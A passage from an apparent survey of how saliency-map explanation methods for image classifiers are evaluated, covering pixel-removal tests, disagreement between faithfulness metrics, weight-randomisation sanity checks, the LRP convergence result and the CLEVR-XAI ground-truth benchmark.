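The rankings were much steadier along a single training run. Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on satellite images and ranked the methods after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. The final ranking differed in only one respect from those at 100 and 150, and slightly more from the one at 50. This suggests that the rankings are not just noise and reflect something about a particular network and its data. But this is a mild test, because networks from the same run share most of what they have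 learned. Retraining the same architecture from different random weights would show whether the ranking holds for the architecture or only for one set of weights.

Duan and colleagues also tested ROAD, which fills removed pixels with blends of their neighbours, on two combinations of network and data set, using both removal orders. None of the correlations between the resulting rankings was strong. Two of these comparisons changed only the removal order. Rong and colleagues had found that ROAD improved agreement between the two orders on CIFAR-10, but that improvement evidently does not extend to every network and data set.

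### Metrics that reward meaningless maps

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics, six of which measure faithfulness by changing pixels. They applied the metrics to nine saliency methods and three dummy maps: random values, a Sobel filter and a smooth blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 images from ImageNet with two networks and 2,000 from CIFAR-10 with one.

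Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings of explanation methods. It is the share of pairs of methods that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. No two faithfulness metrics agreed significantly on every combination of network and data. By contrast, two measures of a map's concentration had a tau between 0.94 and 1. Metrics can therefore agree closely, but these two do not measure whether a map is faithful.

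Stassin and colleagues then changed the replacement value between black, white and two kinds of random value. For pixel flipping, which removes single pixels, tau between the resulting rankings sometimes fell below 0.2. A tau of 0.2 means that 60 per cent of the pairs of methods keep their order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Rankings from Selectivity, a related metric that removes square patches, were far more stable, with tau always above 0.85. Samek and colleagues used 9×9 regions in their main experiment, so their ranking may depend less on the replacement value than rankings from single pixels do. Their ranking might still depend on that value, since the two experiments compared different methods on different networks.

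No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummy maps low. Pixel flipping and Selectivity both ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. The central blob ranked first or last on another metric, depending on the data set.

Not all of these results are failures of the metrics. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so a central blob will often cover what the network relies on. Edges carry information about shape, so a Sobel filter can also find relevant pixels by luck. The random map favors neither the center nor edges, so its success is better evidence that the altered images confuse the network for reasons unrelated to the importance of the removed pixels, such as the fine texture that scattered replacements add all over the picture.

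### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

A researcher who knows that rankings depend on the settings could choose the settings that favour a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show how easy this can be in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. On MNIST, when removed pixels were replaced with uniform noise, sensitivity analysis scored best at 20.23 (lower is better), ahead of KernelSHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). When the pixels were blurred instead, LRP scored best at 19.31, ahead of sensitivity analysis (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87). Both replacements are common in published work.

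They then searched for settings that would favour each method in turn. The search covered three sizes of removal step, three replacement values and two choices about rescaling the maps, 18 combinations in all. The winners were as follows:

| Settings | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | Sensitivity analysis | Sensitivity analysis | LRP | Sensitivity analysis |
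| Chosen to favour LRP | LRP | Sensitivity analysis | LRP | Sensitivity analysis |
| Chosen to favour sensitivity analysis | Sensitivity analysis | Sensitivity analysis | Sensitivity analysis | Sensitivity analysis |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | Sensitivity analysis | Sensitivity analysis | KernelSHAP | Sensitivity analysis |

On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, any of the three methods could rank first, but some of the margins were narrow. KernelSHAP beat sensitivity analysis by 19.55 to 19.95 on 500 images, a difference that may be due to chance.

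Sensitivity analysis won in every row on FashionMNIST and ImageNet, but it had the worst average rank on both data sets when Wickstrøm and colleagues averaged each method's rank over all the settings. It must therefore have lost under settings that the search did not select, so its wins don't show that the ranking resists manipulation. The search looked for a large total difference between the favoured method's score and the others' scores, rather than for a first place. A researcher who tried all 18 combinations and reported the most convenient one could probably distort the ranking more.

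Wickstrøm and colleagues also optimised the settings for each method separately, which lowered the score of LRP on ImageNet from 129.61 to 41.48. The new score is hard to interpret by itself because larger steps, for example, can shorten the curve and reduce the scores of all methods. But the change shows that comparing a new method's score with numbers copied from an earlier paper that used other settings is misleading.

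### Ranking the rankings

If each setting gives a different ranking, one remedy is to combine many of them. Duan and colleagues do this with a score called Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they count the share $P$ of the 26 cases in which $p$ beats $q$. They then look for scores $\kappa$ such that

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

If $p$ wins 20 cases of 26, for example, the difference should be the natural logarithm of 20/6, about 1.2. Eight methods give 28 such equations but only eight unknown scores, so in general the scores can fit the equations only approximately. The result was as follows:

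| Method | Meta-Rank |
|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 2.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Sensitivity analysis | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The first large comparison gave quite a different result, with LRP first, deconvolution second and sensitivity analysis last. It is also odd that gradient×input came first here and LRP fifth, because LRP with a small epsilon gives the same map as gradient×input on a pure ReLU network. The gap suggests that this comparison used another LRP rule, or that the networks contained layers the proof does not cover. Gradient×input has only a small lead over integrated gradients, equivalent to winning about 56 per cent of the cases if the scores use natural logarithms.

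The average depends on which cases go into it, so a different mixture could give a different order. Ten of the 26 cases use the same set of satellite images, and half of them remove the least relevant pixels first. Duan and colleagues hope that errors caused by unfamiliar images will largely cancel out over many cases, but adding cases will not remove an error that favours the same kind of map every time. Song and colleagues found that smooth maps had this kind of advantage on three data sets.

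Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages a method's rank over all the reasonable settings. On this scale 0 is best. Over their four data sets, LRP had the best average at 0.29, followed by KernelSHAP at 0.31 and sensitivity analysis at 0.41. The standard deviations were 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30, so the difference between LRP and KernelSHAP means little. Averaging makes it harder to favor a method by choosing one convenient setting, but somebody still has to decide which settings are reasonable. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier.

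They also point out that average ranks depend on which methods are compared. Suppose method A beats method B in two settings out of three, so A has the better average rank. Two more methods, C and D, are then added. They rank third and fourth in the first two settings, but between B and A in the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so B has the better average even though neither method's scores have changed.

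Ranks also don't show how far one method is ahead of another. Averaging AOPC values keeps this information, but gives the most weight to networks and images whose outputs can fall furthest. Normalising AOPC solves this by giving the worst possible removal order a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. For the earlier three-pixel neuron, the six possible orders have AOPC values from 1 to 4, so the LRP order, with 4, gets a normalised score of 1, and the sensitivity order, with 2.25, gets 0.42. If a second network's outputs were ten times as large, its raw AOPC values would be too, but its normalised scores would be the same. With 100 regions there are far too many orders to try, so evaluators must search for the best and worst, and any error in the search affects the score. The normalised score also still depends on the replacement value.

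A combined ranking is most useful to someone who must recommend a method without knowing where others will apply it. Gevaert and colleagues advise people with a particular network to test the methods on that network. They suggest running a pilot study on a few images, then keeping the metrics with a high alpha and dropping those that duplicate each other. In their ImageNet example, they used 64 images and discarded every metric with an alpha below 0.3. The remaining metrics still disagreed. Grad-CAM scored better than DeepSHAP on most of them but clearly worse on two, one that removes whole segments and one that counts the pixels needed to change the prediction.

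Selecting metrics by alpha is itself risky, since a metric can be consistent because it measures something simple and irrelevant. File size, for example, would probably rank saliency methods in much the same order on every image. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) shows that consistency is not enough to justify choosing a metric. The study used eight metrics to evaluate maps that explain a network's uncertainty instead of its prediction, on MNIST and a table of wine measurements. Most of the metrics ranked the methods consistently from one sample to the next, but agreement between the methods was low, and Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is sufficient.

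## The case for tests that remove no pixels

An edge detector uses no information about any network, yet its output can look much like a saliency map, and it has outscored saliency methods in some removal tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that a map must meet a more basic requirement, which is to depend on what the network learned. A map that stays the same after someone erases the network's training can't help anyone find out what the network learned or where it goes wrong.

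Some researchers alter the network and leave the image intact, so their tests avoid off-distribution images. Others alter neither and build tasks for which they know the relevant pixels in advance.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues compute a saliency map for a trained network. They then replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again. They randomise the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights remain. In a second version, they randomise a single layer and keep the learned weights in all the others.

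"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. Its other experiments used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. On MNIST, the two networks reached 99.2 and 98.7 per cent accuracy respectively.

To measure how much a map changed, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new pixel scores, once with the signs and once with absolute values. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each map. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four were within 0.002 of zero.

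The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues report that randomising any number of layers left these two methods' maps unchanged.

That last finding was partly due to a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the code that had kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their version of the test, the guided backpropagation map still stayed the same when they randomised only the last layer of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, so the method still fails, though less completely than first reported.

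Whether gradient×input and integrated gradients pass depends on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several steps of randomization, and SSIM, the histograms and the absolute rank correlation all showed a clear resemblance to the original maps. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the lasting resemblance to the multiplication by the input. When they multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the product still looked like the image, especially for digits, whose background pixels are zero and therefore always score zero.

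Even a plain gradient can show edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a single 3×3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The derivative at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area all nine neighbours are in the same state, so the derivative is constant. Near an edge the states differ, and the derivative changes. This happens with random weights too, so a map with crisp outlines is not evidence that the network learned anything about the object.

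### Training on random labels

The second test checks whether a map depends on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same kind of network until its output matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of those images. It could only do this by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images was at chance level. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In their example, CT scans are given random diagnoses, and an explanation that does not change as a result could not have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

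The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a lot, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit. Someone who saw only these maps could mistake them for a sensible explanation. In the gradient×input and integrated gradients maps, many signs flipped but the shape of the digit remained.

Sensitivity analysis came last in the 2015 removal ranking, even though it uses the size of the gradient, which passes these tests. But the tests provide little evidence about the two methods that ranked above it. Adebayo and colleagues did not test deconvolution or LRP's alpha-beta rule. They tested LRP's epsilon rule only on MNIST, in an appendix. On a ReLU network with a negligible $\epsilon$, that rule gives the same map as gradient×input, so it should get the same mixed result.

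### Why some backward rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested LRP, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and several related methods. All except DeepLIFT and one LRP rule produced maps that hardly depended on the network's later layers. The researchers also explain mathematically why this happens for LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

Under this rule, the backward pass through a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with the entries

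$$Z^+_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}$$

None of the entries is negative, and each column adds up to 1. The whole map is a product of such matrices, applied to a vector $v$ that contains the score of the class to be explained and zeros for all other classes:

$$R = Z^+_1 Z^+_2 \cdots Z^+_n\, v$$

Each multiplication replaces the columns of the product so far with weighted averages of those columns, so they become more alike. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of ever more non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, as long as the matrices settle down to a limit that has no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. A rank-1 matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^T$, and

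$$c\,\gamma^T v = (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

The result is always the same pattern $c$ multiplied by a number, so changing the class or the last layers can only rescale the map or flip its sign.

For example, take a network with two neurons in every layer and two classes, "cat" and "dog", and suppose every layer has the matrix on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

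The relevance for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the relevance for "dog" as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers they are (0.50016, 0.49984) and (0.49984, 0.50016), which are practically the same explanation. The matrix on the right also has columns that add up to 1, but it contains negative entries. After five layers it gives (16.5, −15.5) and (−15.5, 16.5), so the explanations for the two classes remain different. Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding this convergence, although a small amount may not be enough.

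A real network has a limited number of layers, so they measured how far the convergence goes in practice. They used a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with each of two random vectors, sent both back towards the pixels and calculated the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that both vectors led to the same pattern.

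| LRP rule | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Epsilon rule with $\epsilon$ near zero | None; equivalent to gradient×input |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | Very fast, and covered by the proof |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | Cosine of at least 0.99 |
| $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = -4$ | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50; noisy maps |
| Epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, alpha-beta rule in the convolution layers | None in the fully connected layers; begins where the alpha-beta rule takes over |

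With the combined rule in the last row, the upper layers of VGG-16 could still strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but could not change which details stood out within them.

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation apply a ReLU to the backward signal, so their backward pass is not a chain of matrices and the proof does not cover them. They still failed the experiments. DeepLIFT passed because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

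The most damaging result for the alpha-beta rule comes from changing the class being explained while leaving the trained weights unchanged. On a trained VGG-16, the rule with $\alpha = 1$ gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph. Across the test images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

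A removal test can easily miss this. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and the test usually records only the output for one class, so a map that marks the main object whichever class it is supposed to explain will do well. Two of the maps that beat sensitivity analysis in the 2015 comparison fail here. They are deconvolution, which took second place, and LRP with the alpha-beta rule at $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. Sixt and colleagues did not test the best LRP setting in that comparison, the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 100$, and their proof does not apply to it because its matrices can contain negative entries.

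Maps of this kind may still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that practitioners have used them successfully to detect spurious correlations, and proposes that they represent the input information a network uses in its decision rather than a score for each input. Sixt and colleagues similarly concede that the maps may be useful for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where low-level local features are enough to predict the disease.

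### The reply from the inventors of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend the methods that failed. Five of the six researchers helped devise LRP. The group accepts that a map should depend on the network's weights but objects to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

They first ran both kinds of test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the removal test, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores and replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy of the image. In this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test, where they randomised the weights from the top down, guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient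 methods.

Their first explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares their average scores by a factor that compares their patterns. The pattern factor is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where $C$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and $C$ is 0.02. If the old and new maps have a covariance of 0.5, this factor is about 0.5. If they are unrelated, it is about 0.01. A method that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score, although its maps would explain nothing. The same problem affects the rank correlation and the mean squared difference. Gradients of deep ReLU networks vary almost like noise from pixel to pixel, so Binder and colleagues think that part of the gradient's success has nothing to do with the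 weights.

Their second explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whatever the weights in $g$. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. In a VGG-16 with random layers above the twelfth, LRP still left the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass unmarked.

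Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of inputs, and every activation in the large group $X_L$ is at least $K$ times every activation in the small group $X_S$. If its weights are random with mean zero, and the total from the large group happens to be positive, the probability that the total from the small group exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( \frac{1}{K} \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}} \right)$$

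This is about 3 per cent with groups of equal size and $K = 10$, and about 9 per cent if the small group has nine times as many members. The neurons that respond strongly to a face or a flagstick will therefore probably still dominate the output after randomisation, so a map that continues to mark the face is not necessarily wrong.

Residual networks such as ResNet-34 have connections that carry activations past a layer without applying any weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, the LRP map hardly changed, but the network's outputs for the 1,000 classes also remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

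These arguments work well against a ranking by SSIM, but less well against Sixt and colleagues, whose cat and spaniel maps came from a trained network with no random weights. Noise can make a gradient map look more sensitive to the class than it is, but it can't explain why two maps for different classes are nearly identical.

Binder and colleagues recommend randomising a network's weights only as a yes-or-no test of whether they affect the map. They concede that removal tests are imperfect, since the altered images are partly implausible and the measurements depend on what replaces the removed pixels. They still prefer removal tests because these examine the trained network that people will use rather than a randomised one.

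The choice of data also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain two objects and trains a separate network to recognise each one. The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test, marking the object that decided the label and producing maps that differed visibly from those of a random network. Training for a different task changes all the layers, including the early ones that guided backpropagation depends on, which may be why that method passes here but fails when only the last layer is random.

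### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the flaws in the randomisation test. Their first version deals with noise in the maps by adding slight random noise to the image 50 times and averaging the 50 resulting maps before comparing the original network with the randomised one. They also randomise the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers can pass on their activations.

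As Binder and colleagues had predicted, averaging made the gradient methods look worse, while guided backpropagation and LRP with $\alpha = 1$ hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging 50 copies can remove accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

Their second version does without similarity measures. It randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex:

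$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, $q$ is 0.25. A higher $q$ counts as better because a random network is expected to give a less informative map.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on a small network with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was best in every test. Even when the networks' weights were fully random, none of the maps became as disordered as pure noise.

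This version can miss changes in the map because a histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomisation moved every high score to a different part of the image, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero. If a map is already noisy for the trained network, its entropy also has little room to rise, so the test may now be biased against noisy maps instead of towards them.

### Questions about rendered scenes

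Another approach is to choose a task in which the relevant pixels are known. People have long compared saliency maps with outlines of objects, but *AttributionLab* (2023) repeats a common warning that a network may use different features than a person would. The task therefore has to be one that the network can hardly solve without using the pixels known to be relevant.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of simple solids on a plain grey surface. Each picture shows 3 to 10 objects that vary in shape, size, colour and material, and comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because a program places the objects and writes the questions, it can mark exactly which pixels belong to the object a question is about. The benchmark has 10,000 pictures, 39,761 simple questions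 about one object, and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting or comparing objects.

Which object matters depends on the question, so a method can't succeed just by marking the most conspicuous object. The pictures are unaltered and of the same kind as the training pictures. Arras and colleagues trained the network themselves, and it answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly.

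They measured two things. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target object:

$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Here $G$ is the set of the target's pixels, and the scores are made non-negative beforehand. A map that spread its relevance evenly over the picture would have a mass accuracy equal to the target's share of the picture. Rank accuracy is the share of the $|G|$ top-ranked pixels that lie on the target, where $|G|$ is the number of pixels in the target. If the target has 200 pixels and 150 of the top 200 fall on it, the rank accuracy is 0.75.

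For correctly answered simple questions, the average mass accuracies were as follows:

| Map | All targets | Large targets only |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Excitation backpropagation (LRP with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ in every layer) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 |
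| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Deconvolution and Grad-CAM came last by a wide margin. LRP ranked first for both groups of targets, but the order of the other methods differed between the groups. On large targets, the gradient moved above guided backpropagation and even integrated gradients.

Arras and colleagues, who include one of LRP's inventors, tuned every method on the benchmark itself and reported the best version of each. This shows every method at its best, but it favours methods with many settings, such as LRP, which allows a choice of rule for each part of the network. The best LRP version used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in the hidden layers and a special rule for the input. Using the epsilon rule in all layers did very badly. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 with a black reference image, the usual choice, and came third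 only because a grey one was used instead. SmoothGrad and VarGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings their inventors recommend. Someone without such a benchmark would not know which version to pick.

### Does the network use the object it should use?

The benchmark depends on the assumption that the network looks at the target object. Arras and colleagues support this assumption with questions about colour, which can be answered only by looking at the object. When they tuned and tested the methods on these questions alone, the scores barely changed, and the three best methods gained no more than 0.02. They infer that the network focuses on the target for the other questions too.

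This check is somewhat circular, because it uses the maps to decide where the maps ought to point. It also ignores that, to find the tiny cyan sphere, the network must tell it apart from a large cyan sphere or a tiny cyan cube nearby, so some relevance on those neighbours may be correct. LRP, excitation backpropagation and integrated gradients placed over 90 per cent of their relevance on objects, so most of what missed the target fell on other objects rather than the background. The benchmark counts all relevance outside the target as error. A more direct check would be to render the same scene with one object repainted or missing and see whether the answer changes. Such a picture would still look like the training pictures, unlike an ordinary photograph with a grey patch.

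Researchers can also build a known answer into the data. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing data sets so that they knew which features should receive credit. They tested three kinds of explanation (saliency maps, rationales and attention weights) and found several deficiencies. They recommend testing any new method on such data before using it in practice.

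Suppose we shuffle the labels of a set of bird photographs, so that the birds give no information about the class, and then add a small red square to every image of one class. A network that does much better than chance on new images must be using the square. With the original labels, it might use the square, the bird or both, and we couldn't tell which from accuracy alone.

Even with shuffled labels, there is some doubt about which pixels a map should mark. The network may respond only to one corner of the square, and a faithful map would then leave the rest unmarked. For images of the other class, the evidence is the absence of a square, and it is unclear which pixels should get credit for that.

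*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares pairs of networks and pairs of images, so the evaluator only needs to know that a feature matters more in one case than in the other. In its tests, some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to features that mattered little.

### Which disagreements are real

A map can pass a randomisation test and fail a removal test, or the reverse, because the two tests check different things. For example, a map of random numbers generated from the network's weights changes completely whenever a weight changes, so it passes any randomisation test, but it ranks the pixels no better than chance. An edge detector always fails the randomisation test, yet it may rank pixels fairly well if the network relies on edges. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) generalises the point and traces many reported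 failures to people using a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

| Map | 2015 removal ranking | Weight randomisation | CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Last (as sensitivity analysis) | Passes | Weak |
| Deconvolution | Second | Fails | Among the last two |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | Close behind the epsilon rule, which won | Fails | First |
| Guided backpropagation | Not included | Fails | Middle |
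| Grad-CAM | Not included | Passes | Among the last two |

The gradient's results are consistent with each other. The gradient depends on all the weights, but it is noisy and describes the effect of tiny changes, so it is a poor guide to where the evidence is. Grad-CAM's results are also consistent, because its maps can change with the weights and still be too coarse to outline a small sphere.

LRP's first place in CLEVR-XAI is compatible with the proof by Sixt and colleagues, even though the proof covers the winning rule. The question changes the activations in the forward pass, and the matrices in the backward pass are made from those activations. The map can therefore depend on the question even if it doesn't depend on which answer is being explained. CLEVR-XAI doesn't test whether the map depends on the answer. The target is the cyan sphere for both "metal" and "rubber", so a map that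 is the same for both answers doesn't score lower.

Researchers disagree about what an alpha-beta map shows about a class. Samek and colleagues list the separation of evidence for a class from evidence against it as an advantage of LRP. If the maps for "cat" and "spaniel" are nearly the same, this rule lacks that advantage on this network. Arras and colleagues reply that we should expect similar maps, because an ImageNet classifier detects all the important features in a picture and sorts them into classes only in its last layer. This may well be true of the network, but the sorting in the last layer produces the answer "cat", and a map that omits it cannot explain why the answer was not "spaniel".

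The other real conflict is about which LRP rule to use. In the group's 2016 removal experiment with photographs, the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 1$ did best and $\alpha = 1$ came last. In CLEVR-XAI, $\alpha = 1$ did best and the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0.001$ did very poorly. Both tests are meant to show whether a map finds the pixels that a trained network used, so different aims do not explain the reversal. The networks, tasks and values of $\epsilon$ all differed, and nobody has run both tests on the same network with the same rules to find out which difference caused the reversal.

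## What should replace a removed pixel

Every removal test has to replace the removed pixel with something, and the choice of replacement can change which saliency map ranks higher, as it did for gradient×input and DeepSHAP on CIFAR-10. The ranking can change even for a single linear neuron, which applies the same weights to every input, familiar or not. So although deep networks may respond erratically to images unlike their training data, this can't be the only cause.

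### The same reversal in one neuron

Take again the neuron with weights (3, 1, −2) and pixel values (1, 4, 1), whose output is 5. Gradient×input gives the scores 3, 4 and −2, so it removes the pixels in the order 2, 1, 3. The signed gradient uses the weights themselves as scores and removes them in the order 1, 2, 3. (Sensitivity analysis ignores the sign, so its order is 1, 3, 2.)

| Replacement value | Order | Outputs | AOPC |
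|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient×input | 5, 1, −2, 0 | 4 |
| 0 | Signed gradient | 5, 2, −2, 0 | 3.75 |
| −2 | Gradient×input | 5, −1, −10, −4 | 7.5 |
| −2 | Signed gradient | 5, −4, −10, −4 | 8.25 |

Gradient×input wins with zero and loses with −2. The reason is simple. Before removal, pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the output, and afterwards it contributes $w_i r$, where $r$ is the replacement value. Its removal therefore lowers the output by

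$$\delta_i = w_i\,(x_i - r)$$

In a linear model these falls add up, and a pixel removed early counts at every later step too. With $d$ pixels, and $\delta_{(k)}$ for the fall caused by the $k$-th pixel removed,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{d+1} \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\,\delta_{(k)}$$

The multipliers shrink from $d$ to 1, so the sum is largest when the largest falls come first. The best possible map ranks pixels by $w_i(x_i - r)$, and that ranking changes with $r$. For the example neuron, it changes three times:

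| Replacement value | Best order | Map that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | Signed gradient |
| −0.5 to 1 | 2, 1, 3 | Gradient×input |
| 1 to 2 | 2, 3, 1 | Neither |
| Above 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Signed gradient, reversed |

No single replacement value makes the order of sensitivity analysis the best one here.

The rule also applies to replacements from earlier experiments. Bach and colleagues flipped digit pixels from $x_i$ to $-x_i$. In a linear model, flipping a pixel would lower the output by $2 w_i x_i$, twice the drop from setting it to zero, so both replacements favour the same ranking. Random noise has the same average effect on a linear model as a constant equal to the noise's mean, so it is no more neutral than a flat grey.

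Even "zero" is ambiguous. It is the mean colour if the software first subtracts that colour from every image, and black if the software scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

On a linear model, integrated gradients scores each pixel by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its value in the reference image. Setting the reference to the test's replacement value therefore guarantees that integrated gradients ranks first on that model.

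### Two propositions and a wrong sign

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) uses "baseline" to mean the value that replaces a removed pixel. It states that, for linear models with a baseline of zero, the maps with the best deletion score are gradient×input, integrated gradients with a zero reference, RISE and single-pixel occlusion. All four rank pixels by their contribution $w_i x_i$, the weight times the pixel value. RISE gives each pixel half of its contribution plus a constant shared by all pixels, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

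According to the second proposition, the signed gradient and SmoothGrad rank highest when pixels are removed by adding noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These two maps are identical for a linear model because its gradient is the same everywhere.

The second proposition has the wrong sign. Such noise adds 1/2 to a pixel on average, so it raises the average output by $w_i/2$. A map that ranks the largest positive weights first therefore raises the output as fast as possible, which is the worst result on deletion. For the example neuron, removing pixels in signed-gradient order takes the average output from 5 to 6.5, then 7, then 6, for an AOPC of −1.125. The reverse order gives 4, 4.5 and 6, for an AOPC of 0.125, the best of the six orders.

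The proof derives the correct sum but then sorts the weights to maximise it rather than minimise it. The proposition would be true if the noise had a negative average, for instance if it ranged from −1 to 0. A corollary that extends the result to insertion needs the same correction.

The error doesn't damage the main claim, since different replacements still favour different maps, but it matters to anyone using the proposition to predict which map a given noise favours. The paper's experiments also *replace* pixels with noise rather than adding noise to them. Neither proposition covers this case, for which the linear rule is $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$.

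### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

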